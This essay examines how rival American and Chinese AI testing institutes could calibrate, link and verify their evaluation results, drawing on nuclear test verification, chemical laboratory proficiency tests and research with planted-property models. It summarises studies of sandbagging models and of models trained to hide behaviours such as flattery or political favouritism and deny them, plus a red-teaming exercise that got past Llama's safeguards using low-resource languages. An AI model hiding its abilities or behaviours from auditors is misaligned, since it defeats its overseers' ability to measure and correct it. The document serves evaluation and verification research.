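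### Shared prompts and independent answers

The standard error of 4.8 points is calculated as if all 1,200 answers were independent. They would not be if each tester used its 300 prompts on both models, because a disguised request that works on one model is more likely to work on the other. If the verdicts on the two models had a correlation of 0.3, the comparison would be more precise, with a standard error of about 4.1 points.

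If A and B also used the same prompts as each other, the standard error could fall further. With a correlation of 0.5 between their verdicts on the same model, and 0.3 between all other pairs of verdicts, it would be about 3.4 points and z would be 3.5. On the log-odds scale, z would still be only 1.4. The testers could calculate the standard error without guessing the correlations. For each prompt, they would subtract the verdict on the American model from the verdict on the Chinese one, then subtract B's result from A's. The spread of the 300 results gives the standard error. This requires a verdict on each prompt, so they could do it only with prompts they were willing to show each other.

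Sharing prompts also changes what the result means. In February 2026, CAISI and another part of NIST published a statistical guide, AI 800-3, which NIST's *New Report* summarises. It distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. A and B can use shared prompts to learn whether they handle and grade the same requests alike. Separate prompts let them test whether their findings hold for a wider range of requests, but a topic that appears more often in one tester's prompts can look like bias.

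Results are less certain than they appear when the answers are correlated. Suppose each tester got its 300 answers by running 60 prompts five times each. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found correlations of 0.59 to 0.95, depending on the model, between repeated answers to the same coding problem. At those correlations, the 300 answers would provide only as much information as about 60 to 90 independent ones. The standard error in the favouritism example would be about 9 to 11 points, and even the percentage-point result would no longer be notable. Thirty rewordings of the same request would cause a similar problem. New prompts therefore usually add more information than repeats, unless the testers care only about the fixed set of prompts.

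### How many models

Even with perfect data on two models, A and B could not tell whether a difference applied to Chinese models in general or only to the one they tested. Suppose the gap between A's and B's scores varies from model to model by a standard deviation of 6 points, for reasons unrelated to nationality. With one model per country, the standard error of the 12-point result is about 10 points, and unlimited prompts would reduce it only to 8.5. With four models per country and 300 prompts per model, it is about 5 points. The testers would need about seven models from each country to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true 12-point bias.

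The 6 points are an invented figure, and the real one cannot be measured from the published scores for R1-0528 alone. A first exchange could therefore use harmless public tests on many models to learn how much the gap normally varies.

The state testers already have suitable software. Britain's AI Security Institute has published HiBayES, a framework for hierarchical statistical models, which analyse repeated answers, questions, subject areas and AI models together. NIST's guide demonstrates a related method on 22 AI models. Both methods could include a term for the tester and one for the interaction between tester and AI model.

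### CAISI's capability scale

The example so far compares percentages, but CAISI's overall capability ratings come from item response theory. Psychologists developed this method for exams, to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. CAISI treats models as students and tasks as questions. The probability that a model succeeds on a task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

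Here θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. When they are equal, the model succeeds half the time. The log-odds of success are θ − δ, so a tester who uses this method must use the log-odds scale. CAISI scales the units so that 400 points mean a tenfold change in the odds. A model rated 200 points above a task's difficulty succeeds about 76 percent of the time, and one rated 400 points above it succeeds about 91 percent of the time. CAISI's ratings of 800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 999 for Opus 4.6 therefore imply that Opus solves about 76 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

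This version of the model assumes that all tasks separate strong from weak AI models equally well. CAISI chose it because it was simple and predicted results well. More complex versions give each task its own weight, and *Position* (2025) points out that two AI models with the same accuracy can then get different capability ratings because they failed on different tasks. In CAISI's version, AI models with the same weighted score on the same tasks get the same rating.

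Only differences between θ and δ affect the probabilities. If a tester added 500 points to every model's rating and every task's difficulty, its predictions would be the same, so the zero point is arbitrary. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) adds that the estimates depend on which models the tester included. CAISI used 16 benchmarks to rate V4 Pro and 15 to rate GLM-5.2, so even its ratings in those two reports may not be directly comparable. A Chinese tester's rating of 800 could mean something very different from a CAISI rating of 800.

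### Linking two scales

Exam boards can compare two exams with no questions in common if some students sit both. Shared AI models could do the same for rival testers. Each side would rate the models on its own secret tasks and disclose only the ratings, their margins of error and the hashes of the model files. In this invented example, the testers agree beforehand to use models W, X and Y to link their scales:

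| Model | Rating by A | Rating by B | B's rating plus 300 | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 800 | 500 | 800 | 0 |
| X | 900 | 610 | 910 | −10 |
| Y | 1000 | 690 | 990 | 10 |
| Z | 950 | 500 | 800 | 150 |

A rates the three linking models 300, 290 and 310 points higher than B does, an average of 300. Adding 300 to B's ratings brings them within 10 points of A's for these three models, but leaves B's rating of the fourth model, Z, 150 points below A's. On a task that Z should solve half the time according to A's rating, B's adjusted rating implies a success rate of about 30 percent.

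Chance could hardly explain Z's difference of 150 points if all the ratings in the table had the same 95 percent margin as CAISI's rating of V4 Pro, plus or minus 28 points. The standard error of the difference, including the uncertainty in the shift, would then be about 23 points. The difference could still have arisen because A ran Z more skilfully, B used a faulty template, or A's tasks leaked into Z's training data.

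The testers should choose the linking models before they see any ratings. If they had averaged all four differences, the shift would have been 337.5 points. Z would have differed from it by only 112.5 points, and the three sound models would have appeared to differ from it by 27.5 to 47.5 points. Using the median difference would limit this problem. The linking models should also come from both countries. If all of them were Chinese, the shift would include any bias against Chinese models, and the American models would look like the exceptions.

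### When linking fails

Linking works only if both sets of tasks measure the same ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6 in school mathematics but trailed far behind on abstract puzzles. If A's test consisted mainly of puzzles and B's of mathematics, V4 Pro would look like an exception even though both testers had measured it correctly. Linking cyber ratings with cyber ratings is therefore safer than linking overall scores. Language could cause the same problem. If Mandarin made B's tasks equally harder for every model, the shift would absorb the effect, but if it affected some models more than others, those models would look like exceptions. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) examines this problem.

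Tests of agents rate a model together with its harness, the software that lets it act as an agent. A guide from Stanford AIMS Lab warns that the model's estimated ability then partly reflects the harness. A harness that raises every model's log-odds of success by the same amount doesn't distort comparisons between models, but one that a developer designed around its own model would create an interaction, helping that model more than others.

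Using a single shift also assumes that one point means the same on both scales. If B's grader made many random errors, B's ratings of strong and weak models would be too close together. The testers could estimate a stretch factor as well as a shift. In the example, the best-fitting factor is 1.04 and Z still stands out by about 154 points, but three models are too few to check both the factor and the shift properly. The linking models also need to cover the range of interest. Models rated from 800 to 1000 give little evidence of how the scales compare at 1400.

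The number of tasks also limits precision. Under CAISI's formula, a task gives the most information about a model that solves it about half the time. If the difficulties are already known, a rating with a margin of plus or minus 50 points requires about 185 such tasks. If the test has become so easy that the model solves nine tasks in ten, it requires about 515. With only 40 tasks, the size of Cybench, the margin would be at least 108 points. If both testers had used tests that small for all four models, Z's difference of 150 points would be about 1.7 standard errors, which is weak evidence.

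Those calculations treat the difficulties as known, but a tester has to estimate them from the models it has run. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, compared four estimation tools under 18,000 simulated conditions based on six AI benchmarks. The traditional tools were sometimes too slow for large benchmarks. The faster ones could produce unreliable rankings when there were few models or their abilities were unevenly distributed, as they might well be among a dozen open-weight models. Each tester can reduce this problem by including its own country's closed models when estimating difficulty, even if it uses only open-weight models for the link. CAISI fitted its scale to 35 models.

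Linking also discards all information about the absolute level of the ratings. The 300-point shift combines the arbitrary difference between the two zero points with any tendency of one tester to overrate or underrate every model. If B's poor elicitation lowered all its ratings by 100 points, the table would look the same. To find such an error, the testers need samples whose true properties they know.

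## Calibrating testers against known answers

When two testers report similar scores for a model, they have shown that they agree, but both may be wrong. Each score has three parts:

A's score = true value + shared error + A's own error

B's score = true value + shared error + B's own error

A shared error is one that all testers make in the same direction, for instance by stopping their agents too early. Subtracting one tester's score from another's cancels the shared error along with the true value. If a model can solve 70 of 100 tasks and two testers report 40 and 42, their scores differ by only 2 points but are 30 and 28 points too low. Adding ten more testers with the same fault would make the low figure look more reliable without correcting it.

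A reference sample is a test object whose true properties someone knows in advance. Subtracting the known value from A's score leaves A's whole error, including the shared part. Rival states have used this idea for nuclear tests and chemical weapons, and a few research groups have begun to build reference samples for AI.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States estimated Soviet yields from seismic waves that reached stations outside the Soviet Union. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) gives the formula that converts the size of the waves into a yield:

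magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + bias correction

The constants A and B come from past explosions of known yield. The American constants came from tests in Nevada and the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan weakens them less, so a Soviet explosion would look too large without the right correction. The United States had already seen this effect in 1965, when it set off an 80-kiloton explosion called LONGSHOT in Alaska and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. Seismologists using that formula would all have agreed on a figure near 300, and the Americans could detect the error only because they knew the true yield.

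In 1976 the US Air Force began to report Soviet tests well above the 150-kiloton limit. A year later its scientific panel accepted that the estimates needed a bias correction, but recommended one only about half as large as the seismic data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. From 1981 to 1990 American administrations accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. With the best estimate of the correction, a few Soviet tests still came out above the limit, but van der Vink and Paine say random scatter can account for them.

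Officials described seismic estimates as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of readings of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Part of this uncertainty was random, and combining three independent kinds of seismic measurement would have cut the random factor from 2 to about 1.5. The rest was bias, which averaging could not remove but which could be corrected by calibrating against explosions of known yield at the Soviet site. The treaty's original protocol required each side to hand over data on such explosions on ratification. Some senators hesitated to ratify because they doubted the American yield estimates, and the data that would have improved those estimates did not arrive until June 1988.

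The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable down a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and a recorder measures how quickly the cable shortens. The physicist Lamb explains that the shock wave starts out faster when the yield is larger. The administration claimed the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, but that accuracy depends on knowing the properties of the rock and the exact position of the bomb. A one-metre error in the measured distance throws off the yield estimate for a 150-kiloton test by about 50 kilotons.

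Moscow wanted to use seismic measurements. In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try the methods together, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. Each side could use either method to measure one or two explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's site, and methods that proved accurate would become part of the treaty's verification system. The United States set off the first explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988. According to a White House statement from that day (Reagan Library, 1988), the second would follow in September near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Scientists from both countries were to measure yields at both sites and discuss the results, so they could compare the two teams' readings of each explosion.

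In Nevada, with Soviet witnesses present, CORRTEX measured a yield of around 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit of 150. This was not good evidence of a violation, because a method accurate to a factor of 1.3 could give anything from 115 to 195 kilotons for an explosion of exactly 150. American officials had treated similar uncertainty about Soviet tests almost as evidence of guilt.

The explosions were imperfect reference samples because nobody knew the exact yield beforehand, and a visiting team could check its reading only against other measurements or the host's figure. The Soviet Union gave the American government the yields of its own joint explosion and five earlier tests. It agreed to their publication, but the American government refused, so outside scientists had to rely on yields of other explosions from a Soviet journal. A Norwegian station had also recorded four of the explosions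 in the journal, and the yields estimated from seismic readings matched the stated ones within a factor of 1.3. Four explosions are a small sample, but they suggest that calibrated seismic measurement was about as accurate as CORRTEX.

The Bush administration dropped the word "likely" from its accusation in February 1990. According to *The Senate Intelligence Committee's Report on U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance* (Boren, 1990), Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification protocols on 1 June. Ratification followed on 11 December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes this to the success of the joint experiments.

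Van der Vink and Paine give a less flattering account. They argue that seismic methods were already adequate, and that some officials favoured CORRTEX because it could not verify compliance with a complete test ban and would delay one. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an advocacy group, but he and van der Vink also quote a former senior Pentagon official who described the motive in much the same way. If they are right, the technical dispute lasted so long partly because one side found it useful, and a reference sample can't remove that motive.

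### Proficiency tests for chemical laboratories

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely calibrates the outside laboratories that analyse samples from its inspections and from investigations of alleged chemical attacks. It sends samples only to designated laboratories. According to OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026), a laboratory needs recognised accreditation for designation, must have taken part in at least three of the last five official tests, and must have scored at least two A's and a B in the latest three it took.

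According to slides by Atas on Turkey's designated laboratory, each laboratory receives six samples and has 15 days to analyse them and report. One or two of the chemicals are often missing from the databases, so the analysts cannot identify every chemical by looking up a match. OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* adds that the tests cover how a laboratory prepares the samples, documents who has handled them and reports its findings.

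Rivals can take turns grading. Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons* describes a round in which the OPCW's laboratory in The Hague prepared the samples and a Chinese military medical laboratory evaluated the reports. One of the 22 participants was Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The Chinese evaluators gave 19 A's, two B's and a C. Livermore has graded other rounds and received an A for each, so its record slightly overstates how often it has earned an A by analyzing samples.

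A laboratory that does badly may be suspended or lose its designation, and either way the OPCW stops sending it real samples. In March 2026 there were 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries, including two each in the United States, China and Russia. Four were suspended, probably those in India, Japan, Poland and Romania that had received a C or D since 2023. The Indian and Japanese laboratories each followed two C's with a B, which is not enough under the three-test rule. That rule makes lucky passes rarer, since a laboratory with a 70 percent chance of a good result on each test would get three in a row only about a third of the time.

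Even this system has had trouble making its samples realistic. Livermore's *Sample Proficiency Test exercise* describes an earlier format in which laboratories received pairs of containers, one labelled as the sample and the other as a blank. Real samples would arrive as three unidentified containers: the sample, a control and a blank. A laboratory could therefore do well in the test without showing that it could tell the sample from the control and the blank.

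### Models with planted properties

The nearest equivalent in AI is a model trained to have a hidden ability or behaviour. Researchers call these "model organisms", after the animals that biologists study in place of humans. Testers examine the model without knowing what the preparer planted, and the preparer then compares their report with the answer key.

UK AISI ran such an exercise with Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team prepared five models and a second team of three or four people had to say which were sandbagging, or hiding part of their ability. Two were sandbagging and three were honest, though two of the honest models had odd but harmless habits. The first team could prove that an ability was present because it had a secret key that restored it. With the key, a sandbagging model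 had to score at least 10 points higher on at least one test, and the difference had to be statistically significant.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Working time | 160 person-hours | 80 more person-hours |
| Methods | Reading transcripts, new prompts, examining the model's internal activity | Retraining the models as well |
| Sandbagging models caught | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Honest models cleared | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

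Tossing a coin for each model would have given 2.5 correct answers on average, more than the testers got in either phase. The only model they judged fit to deploy after phase 1 was one of the two sandbaggers. A second team using the same methods might well have agreed with them.

Retraining was more useful for measuring ability than for identifying which models were sandbagging. Training on a single correctly worked example from the relevant test brought out the full performance of both sandbagging models, although the testers ran out of time to try this on one of them and the preparers confirmed that result only afterwards. The same training also raised some honest models' scores, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. A tester who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to know whether it was hiding ability. Planted abilities could therefore reveal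 a tester whose poor elicitation lowers all its ratings, an error that linking two testers' scales cannot detect. The known ability is a minimum, though, because the preparers may not have brought out everything either.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set the tester a different task, which was to name a model's hidden behaviour. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, including flattering the user and subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to admit to it. The tester was an AI agent that could talk to each model and then make ten guesses. One of its guesses was right in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58 percent with the best of the added tools.

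These rates are generous because they count ten guesses as a success if one was right, and a human institute could hardly publish its findings on that basis. Every model also had a planted behaviour, so the exercise could not measure false alarms, the problem that caused UK AISI's testers to fail.

The choice of tool could reverse a finding. The agent found one model's scepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 15 of 16 with either of two added tools. Two institutes whose tests differed only in these tools would probably have contradicted each other, and the answer key would have shown which was right.

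A proper calibration would need more models than UK AISI used. If a tester correctly identified 8 of 10 planted models, its true success rate could be from 44 to 97 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 32 of 40, the range would be 64 to 91 percent. The OPCW spreads its tests over several years, and AI institutes could do the same.

### From planted properties to natural ones

A tester that finds planted properties may still miss those that arise in ordinary training, because planting can leave traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal activity of 33 models with planted properties to that of the original models and found signs of the special training. A property that a model picked up gradually, along with everything else it learned, might leave no such clear mark, in which case success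 on planted properties would overstate a tester's skill.

But planting a property can also make it harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 published models trained to follow a hidden rule when deciding, for example, whether to buy a car. The original training had damaged them. Their general chat quality was 86 percent of the unmodified model's, and their written reasoning scored only 47 percent on a measure of how natural it looked. Wang and colleagues then planted the same rules with a gentler method. The more this restored a model's knowledge and chat quality, the more one tool for reading its internal activity tended to improve at recovering the rule. The researchers see this as a correlation, so the damage may not have directly made the rules harder to find.

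AuditBench's results varied just as much with the preparer's choices. Averaged over all tools, the agent's success rate was 51 percent on models made with the easiest of four training recipes and 22 percent on those made with the hardest. Tools that helped on the easy models often made the agent worse on the hard ones. If skill doesn't carry over from one kind of model with planted behavior to another, there is little reason to assume it carries over to models whose behavior arose naturally.

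Taylor and colleagues note that their preparers trained models directly to underperform, as a malicious developer might. They think these models may be harder to catch than ones that come to underperform by accident. This case is useful for rival states because an American tester might worry that a Chinese developer had deliberately hidden an ability in a published model, and a Chinese tester might have the same worry about an American developer.

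Missing a planted ability therefore proves that a tester failed to find something that was there, while finding one shows only that its methods work on that kind of model. To support a broader claim, the tester would have to succeed on models made in several different ways. Even then, nobody could directly measure how well that success carries over to natural properties, because undiscovered ones have no answer key.

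### Who could prepare the samples

The OPCW can prepare samples for American, Chinese and Russian laboratories because all three countries belong to it. AI testing has no comparable body. Singapore ran most of the allied institutes' joint tests and has the necessary skills, but it belongs to a network that China has not joined. If the American and Chinese governments both accepted Singapore as the preparer, their institutes could take turns grading, as Livermore and the Chinese military laboratory have done.

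The two sides could also prepare models for each other, much as each hosted an explosion in 1988. Each would then have a motive to make its samples as hard as possible and to call the other's unfair. But if the preparer hid an ability behind a secret key, as UK AISI's preparers did, the tester would get better proof than a host's stated yield. The preparer would deposit a sealed list of answers before testing began. After the tester reported, the preparer would reveal the secret key, and the tester could confirm on its own machines that the model had the ability all along.

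Honest models are harder to verify, because a preparer can show that a planted ability exists but has no similar way to show that a supposedly clean model hides nothing. Taylor and colleagues could not reliably verify that a model had truly lost an ability, so they excluded tests on which an honest model's score had dropped by more than 5 points.

Rivals would need stricter precautions than colleagues do. UK AISI's testers were not allowed to work out which public model each sample came from, because comparing it with the original could have revealed the answer. Nobody could enforce that rule in a foreign institute, so the preparer would have to start from a model it had never published. The planted ability should also be harmless, such as solving puzzles in an invented language, because sending a rival a model with a hidden talent for cyberattacks would be dangerous. Using a harmless ability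 would make the samples safer, but it would also make the test less representative of the abilities that matter.

### Grading against reference models

Preparing planted models takes a lot of resources, and a benchmark can use a simpler reference. AILuminate, a safety benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons released in December 2024, compares each system with a reference built from existing open-weight models. A system is rated "Good" if it gives about as many unacceptable answers as the reference, "Very Good" if it gives fewer than half as many, "Fair" if it gives 1.5 to 3 times as many, and "Poor" if it gives more than 3 times as many. The top grade, "Excellent", requires fewer than 0.1 percent unacceptable answers, regardless of the reference.

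The reference system anchors the scale but doesn't provide a true value, because nobody knows independently how many of its answers are unacceptable. Suppose the reference gives unacceptable answers 2 percent of the time and another system 5 percent, but the grader misses half of the unacceptable answers. It will record 1 percent and 2.5 percent. The ratio is still 2.5, so the system is rated "Fair" either way, and the rating doesn't reveal the grader's error. The same error would matter at the absolute threshold, where the grader would record 0.075 percent for a system whose true rate was 0.15 percent and wrongly rate it "Excellent".

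American and Chinese testers could compare their findings by using a shared reference model. In the earlier invented example, the Chinese model gave harmful answers 2.25 times as often as the American one by tester A's count (45 and 20 percent) and 2.08 times as often by tester B's (25 and 12 percent). If the American model is the reference, both testers would rate the Chinese model "Fair", but they would still disagree about whether 25 or 45 percent of its answers are harmful. To find out which tester grades more accurately, both could grade a few hundred answers that a joint panel had already labelled, although those labels would depend on what the panel agreed to count as harm.

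## Incentives, secrecy and the order of disclosure

A well-calibrated tester can still mislead, because reference samples measure only skill. A tester that plans to bias only its findings on a rival's models has every reason to do well on the samples. It can bias those findings without reporting false figures, by setting a low token limit, leaving out the developer's recommended prompt, picking tests on which one model does badly, or withholding a result.

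### What a state tester might gain

A state tester could have at least four motives, and they push results in different directions.

| Motive | Capability scores | Safeguard results |
|---|---|---|
| Make a rival's model look weak | Lower | More harmful answers |
| Make a rival's model look dangerous | Higher in cyber and biology | More harmful answers |
| Make its own country's model look safe | Lower in cyber and biology | Fewer harmful answers |
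| Hide how well it can test | Lower, or unpublished | Fewer weaknesses, or unpublished |

The first two motives, making a rival's model look backward and making it look threatening, would bias capability scores in opposite directions, so bias is hard to detect from a single score. CAISI gave DeepSeek-R1-0528 a higher Cybench score than Shanghai AI Laboratory did, which doesn't fit the first motive but could fit the second. CAISI also scored the model higher on general knowledge. This is better evidence of good faith, because a high score there does little to make a model look dangerous. Both motives would bias safeguard results in the same direction, so those results need the closest checking.

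There is good evidence that the American government has such motives. NIST tasks CAISI with representing American interests abroad. CAISI presented its 2025 DeepSeek evaluation as a response to Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs CAISI to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models. South China Morning Post's *Tech war* pointed out that the evaluation called these models "adversary AI".

Nobody has shown that CAISI altered a result, but a tester can also favour one side by choosing which accurate results to publish. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported CAISI's finding that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini cost 35 percent less on average than the best DeepSeek model for the same results. In 2026 CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on most tests. Both findings can be right, since they concern different models, but publishing only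 one would mislead readers.

An alarming result would also be useful to officials who want to restrict Chinese models. In the opinion piece *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) reports that the Defense Department and other agencies already ban Chinese models from government systems, two House committees are investigating the risks, and the State Department has told embassies to publicise the dangers. He thinks protectionism could drive American policy further. He cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for over a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

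China has taken similar steps. According to MacCarthy, the authorities told Chinese users to uninstall Anthropic's models, saying that flaws in them allow American surveillance. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University, reports that China's national vulnerability database classed a flaw in Anthropic's Claude as a "backdoor", and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. Calling a flaw a backdoor is an accusation, because it implies that someone put it there on purpose rather than by mistake. CAISI's mandate to look for backdoors in Chinese systems likewise invites suspicion that flaws in those systems are deliberate.

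Much less is known about the motives of Chinese testers, so the ones suggested here are conjecture. Shanghai AI Laboratory has state backing and trains its own models, so it might gain from making American ones look weak or unsafe. However, it reported low Cybench scores for Chinese and American models alike, which doesn't support that suggestion. MacCarthy also says China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed. If so, a Chinese tester might understate or exaggerate the dangers of a Chinese model, depending on whether they favoured open release or tighter control.

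Beijing has made no known official reply to a CAISI report. Its closest statements concern other disputes. *China opposes drawing ideological lines* (2025) reports that in February 2025, months before CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation, a foreign ministry spokesman objected to "overstretching" the concept of national security. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* reports the ministry's September 2026 response to the charge that Chinese firms had copied American models. Associated Press (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry accused Washington of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry". These statements suggest that Beijing would look for a political motive in an unwelcome test result, but they include no competing measurements.

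### Results that stay unpublished

The public evidence of distortion concerns withheld results, not falsified ones. In October 2024, about 40 researchers in a NIST exercise found 139 new ways to get around the safeguards of several AI systems. These included Meta's open-weight Llama, which gave information about joining terrorist groups when the researchers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. NIST never published the finished report, which spared an American model some bad publicity. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* cites claims by people familiar with the matter that the report was withheld to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said such studies had been very difficult to release under Biden too.

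In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing internally, but it still published reports on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 in July and then Kimi K3, the latter jointly with Britain. If a government publishes its tests of foreign models and keeps its tests of domestic ones private, the public record can be slanted even if every report is accurate. There may be an innocent explanation here, because the AI Action Plan specifically calls for reports on Chinese models.

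The center has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Congress began asking in August why the public reports had stopped. Two former officials said the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, while others think the closer connection could bring the center more money and attention. In China, CAICT's decision to anonymise most of its results also protects developers, though that may not have been the purpose.

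Secrecy affects allies as well. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new closed models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American authorities had tested them (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Britain's AI minister said in October that the institute would keep its early access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). A government cannot withhold a model from an ally once its weights are public, but it can still order its own tester to say nothing.

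The most speculative of the four motives is to hide how well one can test. A high hacking score shows that the tester knows how to bring out a model's ability, and a security agency might prefer that a rival underestimate its testing skill. Security officials' growing influence over CAISI makes this motive more plausible, but no tester is known to have understated a score for this reason.

### A sealed exchange

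If tester A publishes first, tester B can adjust its own result before releasing it, even in good faith. Suppose B found that a model complied with 25 percent of dangerous requests and then learned that A had found 45 percent. B would probably reread its transcripts for harmful answers it had missed. If A had also reported 25 percent, B might never have looked. Rereading because of A's result would bring the two scores closer together, but would make their agreement weaker evidence.

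The testers can avoid this with the same kind of hash that identifies a model file. Each seals its results before seeing the other's:

1. **Fix the protocol.** The testers agree on the models, the file hashes, the settings each must record, the scale for comparing scores and a deadline. Each also publishes a hash of its secret tasks, so that it cannot quietly drop some of them later.
2. **Run the tests.** Each tester writes its results into one file, with its own name, the score for every model, the margins of error and any failed runs.
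3. **Seal the results.** Each tester adds a long random string, called a salt, to its file. It calculates the hash of the whole and publishes only the hash.
4. **Reveal.** Once both hashes are public, each tester hands over its file, including the salt.
5. **Check.** Each tester calculates the hash of the file it has received. If it matches the published one, the sender has not changed the file since sealing it.

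The random 256-bit salt stops a rival from guessing the result. If a file contained only a percentage with one decimal place, there would be just 1,001 possible files, and a rival could hash them all in well under a second to see which one matched. With the salt, there are far too many possible files to try. The file also includes the tester's name, so that another tester can't copy the hash. Without the name, B could publish A's hash as its own, wait for A to reveal its file, and then present the same file. Each tester must publish only one hash, because otherwise it could publish hashes of several different results and reveal only the most convenient one.

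One side still has to hand over its file first, and the other can then keep its own result secret, although it cannot change what it sealed. To limit this risk, the testers could seal a separate file for each model and take turns revealing them. If one side refused after the first model, the other would have given away only one result. They could also give both files to a third party they trust, which would release them together.

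A refusal might be the decision of the tester's superiors. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that in both countries the people who know most about testing models often lack political authority. CAISI could seal a result in good faith and then be ordered not to reveal it. The published hash would at least show that CAISI had sealed something.

Experts who favour exchanges disagree about how far each side's actions should depend on the other's. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends "parallel" action, in which neither side makes its own testing conditional on a concession, and credits the idea to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has made a proposal based on reciprocity, including an exchange of evaluation methods, according to a summary in the newsletter aisafetychina.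 A sealed exchange needs reciprocity only for the reveal, and if one side backed out, the other could still publish its own file.

Sealing a result doesn't prevent it from being false from the start. B can write 25 percent into its file without running any tests, and the hash will still match. It can also run a test several times and seal only the run it likes. On the agent test whose scores had a standard deviation of 5.4 points from run to run, the best of five runs would on average be about 6 points above the true mean, even though every figure in the file would come from a real run. Someone else has to repeat the test to detect either trick.

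### What outsiders can rerun

Anyone with enough hardware can repeat a test if the weights, tasks, settings and grading rules are all public. A tester who publishes a false score on such a test takes a risk, since a university in a third country could expose it. Keeping the questions private removes that risk. CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it had built privately with universities and federal agencies. Outsiders can check only the results on the public ones.

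Publishing all the private tasks would allow one thorough check, but developers could then train on them. A partial check would expose fewer tasks. If each tester hashed every task separately in step 1, with a different salt for each task, its rival could pick some at random after the reveal and ask to see only those. The hashes would prove that they were the original tasks.

Such a sample can be small if the suspected lie is large. Suppose A claimed that a model complied with 45 percent of its prompts when the true figure was 25 percent. If B reran 50 of those prompts, chosen at random, it would have about a five-in-six chance of finding a rate significantly below 45 percent. Exposing an exaggeration of 5 points would take far more prompts. B would also have to grade the answers by A's rules. Otherwise, the results could differ only because the two states disagree about what counts as harm.

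This method fails for tasks that are too dangerous to show a rival, because one of them might be chosen at random. A neutral institute could inspect those tasks, if both sides trusted one. Technology may eventually help. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) cites early demonstrations of secure environments that keep test data private, and suggests joint work on audits whose results others can verify. Even a perfect audit of this kind would show only that the score came from the sealed tasks, not that those tasks were fair to every model.

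### The tests between OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic, which are commercial rivals, ran their own safety tests on each other's public models in June and early July 2025, and both published their findings on 27 August. The models were closed, so each company tested them through the other's online service. Each also relaxed some of the external safety filters on its own models so that the tests could run.

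Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's half of the exercise in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. They found that OpenAI's o3 often did as well as or better than Anthropic's best public models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests. An Anthropic model graded the conversations. Hiding the models' names from the grader reduced the scope for favouritism, although in rare cases a model named itself. Rival states could hide model names from their graders too.

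Anthropic's team did not claim to compare the two companies precisely, because Anthropic had more access to its own models and more experience with them, and its tools could not run o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model. American and Chinese testers have the same difficulty comparing their own countries' models with the other's, although open weights give them equal access. OpenAI (2025) described its half of the exercise as a way to test each laboratory's models against new and challenging scenarios.

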